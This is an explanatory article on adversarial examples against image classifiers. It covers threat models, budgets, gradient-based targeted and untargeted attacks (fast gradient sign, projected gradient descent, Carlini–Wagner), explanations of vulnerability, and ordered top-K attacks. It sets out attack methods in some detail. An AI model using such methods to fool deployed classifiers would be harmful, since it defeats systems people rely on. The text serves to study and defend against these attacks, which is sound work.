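# Can a skilled attacker make any machine learning classifier give any chosen output?

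## What it means to steer a classifier

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a program file, one label from a fixed list. The list may hold two labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", or a thousand kinds of object. The rules for telling a cat from a dog come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a large set of examples with known labels.

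Classifiers that do well on ordinary test inputs can still fail on inputs designed to fool them. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier return a wrong label, often one the attacker chose in advance. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the problem to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. Lectures and popular summaries often extend this finding to the claim that a skilled attacker can make any classifier give any output. How much of that claim is true depends on which classifiers and outputs it covers and on what the attacker is allowed to do.

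### From pixels to a label

A neural network that classifies pictures computes one raw score, or logit, for each label on its list. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that they can pass for probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the classifier returns the label with the highest value. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the winner is the same before and after.

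An invented classifier with three labels takes a grey picture of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The table gives the formula for each score, then the scores and probabilities for a picture whose correct label is "cat", with every pixel at 0.5, and for two altered versions of it.

| Label | Score | Original picture | $x_1$ down and $x_2$ up by 0.12 | $x_3$ down and $x_4$ up by 0.16 |
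|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | $6x_1 - 4x_2 + 7x_3 - 3x_4$ | 3.0 (84%) | 1.8 (39%) | 1.4 (42%) |
| dog | $-6x_1 + 4x_2 + 7x_3 - 3x_4$ | 1.0 (11%) | 2.2 (59%) | −0.6 (6%) |
| airplane | $6x_1 - 4x_2 - 6x_3 + 4x_4$ | 0.0 (4%) | −1.2 (2%) | 1.6 (52%) |

The classifier labels the original picture "cat" by a wide margin. Darkening one pixel and brightening its neighbour produces "dog", and doing the same to the other two pixels produces "airplane". The initial 84% offered little protection because it doesn't measure how quickly the scores change as the pixels change.

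### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

Both altered pictures are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier mislabels them. The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture and the original. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose beforehand. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use the same animals in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If the target is "dog", a cat picture that the classifier labels "airplane" is a failed targeted attack, though it would count as a successful untargeted one.

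A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. The limit on changes is usually a budget, written epsilon ($\epsilon$), which is the largest perturbation allowed. A norm measures the size of a perturbation by combining the changes to individual values into one number. The max norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation that produced "dog" has a max norm of 0.12 and a Euclidean norm of about 0.17.

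Work on photographs often uses a max-norm budget of 8/255, which means no colour value changes by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03 on the scale of the table. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in both, but moving every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in the max norm and about 12 in the Euclidean norm.

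Neither norm is a good model of human sight. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a whole image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any norm of this family. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets are a highly limited stand-in for real threats, but argue that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too. That defence seems fair, but resisting small bounded changes does not show that a model would resist a forger with scissors and glue.

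Steering a classifier also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights. With the formulas in the table, that person can subtract the "cat" score from the "dog" score, get $-12x_1 + 8x_2$, and see which pixel to darken and which to brighten. For a real network, the attacker can get the same information with calculus. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which vary in detail. OpenAI, in an article on adversarial examples, contrasts a model that returns "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" with one that returns only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture shifts the percentages slightly, so the attacker can see whether the change helped. If the model returns only a label, the label usually stays the same and the attacker learns nothing from the change.

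A targeted attack can also need a larger budget than an untargeted one. In the invented classifier, a perturbation within a max-norm budget $\epsilon$ can raise "dog" or "airplane" relative to "cat" by at most $20\epsilon$. "Dog" starts 2 points behind "cat", so overtaking it takes a budget just over 0.10. "Airplane" starts 3 points behind, so it takes just over 0.15. At a budget of 0.12, an untargeted attack on this picture can therefore succeed, and so can a targeted attack aiming at "dog", but one aiming at "airplane" cannot, however skilled the attacker. Much smaller budgets can be enough for a photograph, because it has far more than four pixels and the effects of small changes to them add up.

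### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker met the goal. Robust accuracy looks at the same contest from the defender's side: it is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) gives the underlying idea as worst-case accuracy under perturbation. In symbols, for a classifier $f$ and a random test input $x$ with true label $y$, the ideal quantity is

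$$\Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big].$$

Researchers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because they would have to check every allowed perturbation. Instead, they run attacks and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. Any published figure based only on attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack could lower.

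An attack's success rate also depends on which pictures are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test pictures right and an untargeted attack spoils 600 of those. Robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate is 75% if only the 800 originally right pictures are counted, and 80% if all 1,000 are counted and the 200 that were already wrong are treated as successes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original must be classified correctly for the altered version to count.

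Some studies instead report the average or median size of the perturbation the attacker needed to succeed. Results for targeted attacks also depend on how the target label is chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran their attacks with a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label for each picture, and the hardest. Only the result for the hardest label bears directly on whether an attacker can get any chosen label.

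### Four claims of different strength

People who call classifiers easy to fool may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that nearly every input has some small perturbation that causes the classifier to give it a wrong label. Robust accuracy near zero shows only this, for a given model and perturbation budget, since the wrong label may always be a similar class, such as lynx for a cat.

The claim that an attacker can give nearly every input any chosen label is stronger than the claim that an attacker can give nearly every input some wrong label. Targeted attacks that succeed for every label would prove both claims. Untargeted attacks can prove only the weaker one, because an attacker might be able to make a classifier label a picture a dog but not an airplane. When there are only two labels, the claims are equivalent, because the one wrong label is the only possible target. Malware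 detectors have two labels, and attackers want only to change "malicious" to "benign".

An even stronger claim is that the attacker controls more of the output than the top label, such as the order of all the labels, the exact probabilities or, in a system that turns speech into text, every word of the transcript. In the invented example, the attacker needs a budget just over 0.10 to make "dog" the top label, just over 0.15 to get the full order dog, airplane, cat, and about 0.33 to raise the probability of "dog" to 99%.

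The last claim is that all of this is true of every classifier under every threat model. The other three each concern a particular model and budget, so experiments can support them. No number of experiments could establish a claim about every classifier, and a single exception would refute it.

Published work easily blurs these claims. The abstract of Carlini and Wagner's paper makes an unqualified claim about neural networks in general, that an attacker can start from an input, choose "any target classification" and find a similar input that the network puts under that label. The body of the paper describes this search only as "often possible". The guide by Vassilev and colleagues is similarly inconsistent. Its section on these attacks defines adversarial examples as samples that an attacker can move to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", while its glossary requires only misclassification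 or misbehaviour.

### The classifier that always answers "cat"

Taken literally, the claim that a skilled attacker can make any classifier give any chosen output is false. A program that answers "cat" to every input is a classifier, because it assigns each input a label from a list. Nobody can make it answer "dog", whatever their budget or knowledge of how it works.

A classifier that ignores its input is useless, but it can have higher robust accuracy than a perfect one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) gives a small example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that range is cut into strips of width $\epsilon$ whose true labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered inputs. Yet every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a strip with the opposite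 label, so an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can flip every answer, and the classifier's robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time whether or not it is attacked, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

The example is contrived because the true label changes within the attacker's reach, whereas shifting the colours of a cat photograph by 3% does not turn it into a photograph of a dog. It does show that a classifier can easily be made immune to steering if accuracy is given up, so the claim is worth testing only for accurate classifiers.

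A short argument in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) comes close to showing that every classifier that gives more than one answer is steerable. If you move gradually from an input that the classifier labels *a* to one that it labels *b*, the label must change somewhere on the way, and at that point an arbitrarily small perturbation is enough to change it. So no such classifier resists small perturbations at every possible input.

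This result is much weaker than it sounds. The label may flip at a blend of two photographs that no camera would produce, and the argument does not show that a real photograph lies near such a point. It also does not let the attacker choose the new label. Ordinary inputs could still have wide zones around them in which the label stays the same, and mathematicians can prove that such zones exist for some classifiers.

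### With no limit, a photograph of a dog

The other extreme is an attacker with no limits, who can get the answer "dog" from an ordinary classifier by replacing the cat picture with a photograph of a dog. The classifier answers correctly, so this reveals nothing about its weaknesses. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) makes the same point with road signs. If someone replaces a stop sign with a yield sign, the system should read "yield".

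If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any picture into any other. The attacker can then get any label as long as the classifier gives each label to at least one picture. Even a budget of 0.5 is too large, because it lets the attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey. The classifier must give that grey picture one label, which will be wrong for every picture that belongs under another, and no improvement in training could change that.

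Gilmer and colleagues say a useful threat model should be non-trivial, meaning that neither attacker nor defender has a practical strategy that always wins. They sort attackers by which inputs the rules allow. The tightest rule allows only changes that a person cannot detect. A looser one lets the attacker alter a given input freely as long as its content survives, as when a pirate crops and re-films a boxing match to get past a copyright filter. Even looser rules let the attacker build the input from scratch, provided that it looks genuine to a human observer or carries a required payload such as working malware.

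Their loosest rule places no restriction on the input, but it is less trivial than the photograph of a dog suggests. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition may hold up anything to the camera, such as a mask, a print or a pattern of noise. If the phone unlocks, the classifier has still made an error, because the owner is not there. The question is not trivial because the input must not truly belong under the label the attacker wants. A small budget is one convenient way to ensure that.

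## An undefended image classifier: any of a thousand labels

A classifier is easiest to attack when it is undefended and the attacker has its weights and can change each input value individually. Researchers have mostly studied this case with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. A typical ImageNet classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 150,528 numbers.

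### Training in reverse

Training lowers a measure of error called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$ for picture $x$. The loss is close to 0 when the network is nearly certain of $y$ and grows as that probability falls. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if one number rose slightly. In training, those numbers are the weights, and each weight is moved a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

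Backpropagation can produce the same kind of list of slopes for the pixels. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, either raising the loss for the true label $y$ to get any wrong label or lowering the loss for a chosen label $t$ to get that label. One forward and one backward pass give all 150,528 slopes, so the attacker does not need to test pixels one at a time. The attacks below differ mainly in how they use these slopes.

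### Every picture an ostrich

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest change $r$ that produces the target label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = t \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of values in the picture. The last condition keeps every value between black and white. The problem is hard to solve as it stands because a label flips abruptly, and until it flips the attacker can't tell whether a change is helping. The loss for the target label falls smoothly, so they put it in place of the condition on the label:

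$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + L(x+r,\, t) \quad \text{subject to } x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalises distortion. If $c$ is too high, the picture barely changes and keeps its old label, and if it is too low, the picture gets the new label but with more distortion than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of $c$, using a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS, and looks for the value that produces the target label with the least distortion.

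They tried this on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and published randomly chosen photographs that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. After the attack, AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. If that figure is a root mean square change per colour value, as in their other experiments, it is less than 2 steps out of 255. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a very similar picture that the network got wrong. These results are good evidence that the attack can produce the label "ostrich", but weak evidence that it can produce the other 999 labels, because they didn't report how often it reached other target labels on ImageNet.

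### One step

L-BFGS needs many passes through the network for each picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the work to a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method, and the version of it for a chosen target, are

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big)$$

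The symbol $\nabla_x L$ stands for the list of slopes, and the sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. A max-norm budget limits each value's change separately, so moving one value less doesn't allow another to move more. The method therefore moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps the attack.

Suppose the attacker gives the invented three-label classifier the grey cat picture and chooses "airplane" as the target. The slopes for the four pixels are about −1.4, 0.9, 12.5 and −6.7, so the method raises $x_1$ and $x_4$ and lowers $x_2$ and $x_3$. With a budget of 0.16, the scores become 3.2 for "airplane", 3.0 for "cat" and −2.2 for "dog". If the attacker instead raises the loss for "cat" without naming a target, the same budget produces "dog".

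On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, the untargeted version made a neural network get 87% of the altered pictures wrong. The network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 97%. The targeted version did much worse when Carlini and Wagner ran it against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. They raised the budget until the attack worked or every budget had failed. It worked on 2% of pictures for a random target label and never worked for the hardest label they tried.

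The invented classifier doesn't show the reason, because its scores are exact straight-line formulas. In a deep network, the slopes change as the picture changes, so a long step in the direction that looked best at the start usually gets the classifier to drop the true label but rarely gets it to choose one particular label out of a thousand.

### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a short step, compute the slopes again at the new picture, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues had already built an attack on this idea. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a closely related version, projected gradient descent, the standard test of a defence. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

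$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection: any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the edge of the budget. For a chosen label, the plus sign becomes a minus and $t$ replaces $y$, as before. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at its original level and always moves the same way reaches its limit after four steps. Later steps matter only for values whose slopes have changed sign along the way.

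Such a search may not find the worst picture within the budget, since it can stop where every small change weakens the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need a lucky starting point, though the evidence covers only small images with ten labels, from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

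### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 question of the smallest change that yields a given label, and changed almost every part of the answer. Their Euclidean version is

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the raw score of label $i$. Apart from the floor at $-\kappa$, the function $g$ is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the target. For the grey cat picture and the target "airplane" it is 3. It falls to 0 when the target draws level with the leader. The number $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target must get, so the attacker can demand a confident wrong answer as well as a wrong answer. Getting the remaining labels into a chosen order takes a different objective.

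They used raw scores because the slope of the cross-entropy loss varies enormously. In their measurements, it averaged about one millionth near the original picture and about one half near the closest successful one. A value of $c$ large enough to start changing the picture is therefore far too large near a successful one, and the search overshoots. Among seven objectives they compared on MNIST, the best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst.

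The attack also avoids clipping by writing each pixel value as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, where $w$ is a new variable. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a legal brightness. A 20-round binary search finds a good $c$, with up to 10,000 steps per round. Finally, the attack rounds the values to whole brightness steps and repairs any damage this causes, so the result is a real image file.

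The test used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly and a sample of 100 of the possible target labels. The table gives the attack success rate and the average size of the change in successful attacks. Max-norm sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1, where one brightness step is about 0.004.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (max norm) | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
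| Repeated gradient sign (max norm) | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner (max norm) | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |
| Carlini–Wagner (Euclidean norm) | 100%, 0.32 | 100%, 0.96 | 100%, 2.22 |
| Carlini–Wagner (number of pixels changed) | 100%, 48 | 100%, 410 | 100%, 5,200 |

Success on the hardest target means success on all the sampled targets, so the result covers about 100,000 photograph-label pairs. This strongly supports the claim that, at least for this model, an attacker with full access can make the classifier give nearly any photograph any label from the list.

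Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change, so the result is striking because the changes were small. A Euclidean change of 2.22 over the 268,203 values of an Inception picture has a root mean square of about one brightness step per value. The attack that changes as few pixels as possible altered about 6% of them for the hardest label. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per picture.

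They overstate slightly when they write that they can reach any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which would change its brightness by one step. The average change is about that small for an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, but for the hardest label it is 0.01, or about two and a half steps. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found, on two other image collections, that reaching a chosen label takes a larger change than reaching an arbitrary wrong one. Even a change of two and a half steps is well below what a viewer would normally notice.

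### Why tiny changes add up

Changing each value in a photograph of a truck by one or two brightness steps can make a classifier label it an ostrich, yet camera noise of the same size does not. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation based on simple addition.

Suppose that near a given picture the score of the target minus the score of the true label behaves like a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values. Suppose each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing a single value by 1/255 moves the difference by about 0.00004, which is negligible. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one gets all of these contributions to point the same way:

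$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

Increasing the target's score by 5.9 relative to the true label's score multiplies the odds of the target against the true label by more than 360. That would put the target ahead even if the classifier had initially given the true label 99% and the target 0.3%.

If a coin decides the direction of each change, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical size of the sum then grows with the square root of the number of values:

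$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The aligned change is 388 times as effective as the noise, though both move every value by the same amount. The noise would need to move each value by about 388 brightness steps to have the same typical effect, but the maximum is 255.

The explanation implies that a model need not be deep or complex to be fooled, and experiments support this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model that is linear apart from a final squashing function to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with a budget of 0.25. Carlini and Wagner found further support in deep networks. As they moved in a straight line from an original picture to its altered version, the target label's raw score rose almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

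Linearity can't fully explain these attacks, though. If a deep network were truly linear around each picture, a single gradient step would be the best possible attack. But the targeted single-step attack fails on 98% of ImageNet pictures, while the repeated version succeeds on 99%. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the original picture. The arithmetic assumes that the average weight stays at 0.01, but a model could in principle use smaller weights when it has more inputs. Addition explains how many small changes can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow this.

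### Useful patterns that people do not see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the weakness to the data. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. The paper defines a feature as any number computed from the picture. For two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $h$ is useful if the average of $y \cdot h(x)$ is above zero, meaning that it agrees with the right label on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker may shift each picture within the budget to make $y \cdot h$ as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change.

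Their main experiment tests whether the changes an attack makes contain such features. For each training picture, they chose a target label, used a targeted attack to alter the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier returned that label, and then relabeled the picture to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with pictures of dogs labeled "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on this set alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled pictures.

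| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most informative row of the table is the last, where every picture of a given class gets the same wrong label. A classifier that learned only from visible shapes would label real dogs as cats, for example, and score well below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The trained classifier scored 43.7%, so it must also have learned something that carries over to real pictures. Apart from the visible shapes, only the small perturbation connected a picture to its new label.

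The experiment shows that non-robust features exist and that ordinary training uses them, but not that every attack relies on them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) introduces a measure that separates attacks that add or remove non-robust features from attacks that do neither, which it calls adversarial bugs. It links these bugs to places where the loss changes sharply, and reports that a training method designed to avoid such places protects against bugs in particular. If that is right, at least two different weaknesses lead to the same wrong label, and fixing one would leave the other in place.

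### Features that share directions

Two more recent proposals concern what happens inside the network. A layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and many researchers think of each concept the network has learned as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes 1,000 label scores from a list of 512 numbers, so some of its label directions must overlap. Researchers use the term superposition for representing more concepts than the space has dimensions. Activating one concept then slightly activates others, which they call interference.

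On ordinary pictures only a few concepts are active and the interference stays small, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, and that the attacker activates each of them by 0.05. Each contributes only 0.005, but together they move the target by 1.0, as much as if the target were really in the picture. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with concepts in place of pixels.

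*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data led the networks to pack in more of them and made the networks easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked inputs, led them to pack in fewer features for the same data. The relation was not perfectly regular, since vulnerability dropped at one point where features paired up in opposite directions, and some networks with the same amount of packing resisted attacks to different degrees.

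They had no way to change the packing in a real ImageNet network, so the evidence there is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to split a layer's activity into separate features. These worked better on versions of ResNet-18 hardened against attack, as one would expect if the hardened versions pack less. In the last stage of the ordinary network, pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't rule out that attacks disturb a network in many ways at once and that the extra active features are a symptom of this.

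Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further by predicting the attacks. They built a small linear network in which the true label of any altered input can be worked out exactly. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between the network's feature directions. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found matched this prediction with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as labels, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

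The overlaps predict an attack's effects less well outside the toy setting. In vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they inserted a narrow layer before the label scores and measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's effect on labels other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. An ordinary ten-label classifier is closer to the second case. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, the correlations were between 0.33 and 0.52. A thousand labels may be packed more tightly than ten, but the experiments didn't include full ImageNet.

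Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that other causes may matter more elsewhere. This seems a fair reading of the evidence so far. The explanations are also compatible, because non-robust features must occupy some direction in the network and the pixel changes that trigger them must still add up. An attacker can use the gradient to find the weakness without knowing its cause.

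### Attack success and random noise

The worked example predicts that a classifier can resist large random changes but fail under tiny, deliberately chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues saw this in their MNIST tests. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when random noise made them almost unreadable. Their attack reduced networks' accuracy to 0% with changes less than a tenth that size.

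The boundary between two labels can be pictured as a surface some distance from the picture, and only the part of a perturbation that points straight at that surface brings the picture closer. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so random noise barely moves the picture toward the boundary. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved bounds of this kind for classifiers whose boundaries don't curve too sharply. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) similarly concludes that a moderate gap between typical inputs and the boundary produces both the apparent stability and the weakness.

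*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, January 2026) measured the size of the difference on ImageNet, using attacks on four undefended classifiers with 2,000 validation pictures. For each successful attack, Rossolini generated random noise of the same size, tilted slightly towards the attack direction, and counted how often it also caused an error. Before rescaling, the component along the attack direction was about one-twentieth as long as the random component. In the linear example, under a Euclidean budget, noise with this tilt would move the score difference by about 0.3, compared with 0.015 for untilted noise and 5.9 for the attack.

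The table gives his results for a max-norm budget of 4/255. All the attacks were untargeted. The last column shows how often the tilted noise caused an error when the tilt followed the 20-step attack.

| Classifier | One-step attack | 20-step attack | Tilted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 100% | 1.5% |
| WideResNet-101 | 87.1% | 99.9% | 1.1% |
| ViT-B | 64.5% | 99.7% | 0.9% |

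So the attack nearly always works, but it follows a direction so narrow that even noise biased towards it almost never does. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per picture on ResNet-50, counting a picture as broken if any one of them worked. This broke a much smaller share of pictures than the attacks did, except at large budgets.

Some directions are less narrow than others. The one-step attack, which is weaker by the usual measure, gave a tilted-noise error rate of 9.4% on ResNet-50, and an attack designed to find broad regions of error reached 10.6%. The pictures at risk from nearly random noise were mostly ones that the classifier was already unsure about. An attack success rate is therefore little help in predicting how a camera's noise will affect a classifier. For security, the comparison shows that an attacker can't expect to find a successful perturbation by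 chance and needs guidance from the model's gradients or its answers. A different network can also provide that guidance, since Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others trained separately.

### Whether newer models do better

Undefended classifiers have become much more accurate since AlexNet, but the 20-step attack at a budget of 8/255 still succeeded on all or almost all pictures for every model in the table. The models differed more under the one-step attack, which succeeded on 64.5% of pictures for ViT-B, a vision transformer from 2020 and the newest of the four, and on 97.7% for VGG-16, from 2014.

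ViT-B keeps a small advantage when the budget is Euclidean. With a budget of 1.0, five steps fooled it on 55% of pictures and 20 steps on 87%, while 20 steps fooled each of the other three models on more than 99%. Raising the budget to 2.0 increased the share for ViT-B to 91%. The jump from five steps to 20 suggests that a longer search would find more errors.

Across four architectures from 2014 to 2020, a change of architecture and years of gains in accuracy did not remove the weakness. These results can't establish how the largest vision models of 2026 would behave. ViT-B's small advantage is against attacks meant only to cause a wrong label, which needed the smallest changes in the Inception v3 results.

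## Dictating more than one label: rankings, shared perturbations and whole sentences

A classifier scores every possible label, and some systems use more than the top one. A photo search, for example, might show the five highest-scoring labels. If an attacker controls only the first, the correct label may still appear among the other four.

An attack that makes a classifier rank a chosen label first often leaves the true label close behind. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With their longest search, the attack put the chosen label first on every photograph, but the true label stayed in the top five for 87% of them, with an average rank of 2.6. This tends to happen because the attack looks for the smallest change that puts the chosen label first. Untargeted projected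 gradient descent pushed the true label down to rank 306 on average, but it made much larger changes and did not control which label replaced it.

### Fixing the first K places

Zhang and Wu therefore defined a stricter goal. An ordered top-K attack succeeds only if the K highest-scoring labels are the attacker's K labels, in the attacker's order. If $z_j$ is the score of label $j$ and the attacker's list is $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the altered picture must satisfy

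$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_K} \quad\text{and}\quad z_{t_K} > z_j \ \text{ for every label } j \text{ not on the list.}$$

With 1,000 labels, an ordered list of K labels requires 999 inequalities, whatever the value of K. K − 1 of them put the list in order, and the other 1,000 − K keep every remaining label below the list's last entry. A longer list is harder to force because more unrelated labels must score highly at once. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) shows a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, for which the attacker's randomly drawn list of 20 began with sea cucumber, barrow, odometer and bloodhound.

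They also suggest why an attacker might care about the order. Suppose a tool sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. The list "moderate, low, minimal" looks like an ordinary low-risk result, but "low, very high, minimal" might prompt someone to check.

Zhang and Wu's own attack first constructs a full set of target probabilities in the right order. The listed labels get target scores of 10, 9.7, 9.4 and so on, and the rest get low scores, slightly higher for labels whose names are close in meaning to the listed ones. The attack then searches for a small change that brings the classifier's output close to those probabilities. For K = 5 on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 81% of attempts with 30 search steps at each of nine settings, and on all of them with 1,000 steps per setting. Success rates from short searches therefore depend on the attacker's computing time as well as the classifier's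 weakness.

### Working backwards from the last layer

Zhang and Wu's attack usually fails on longer lists when the search is short. When Paniagua and colleagues reran it on ResNet-50 with 60 steps, it succeeded on 10% of attempts at K = 10 and on none at K = 15 or 20.

Part of the trouble is that an attack may push up labels that are already in the right order. Suppose the attacker wants the top three labels to be 2, 3, 1, and the classifier currently ranks all five as 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three chosen labels are already in the right relative order, so the attack only needs to move 4 and 5 below them. A version of the Carlini–Wagner objective extended to lists doesn't account for this and pushes up all three chosen labels at once, which can put them out of order.

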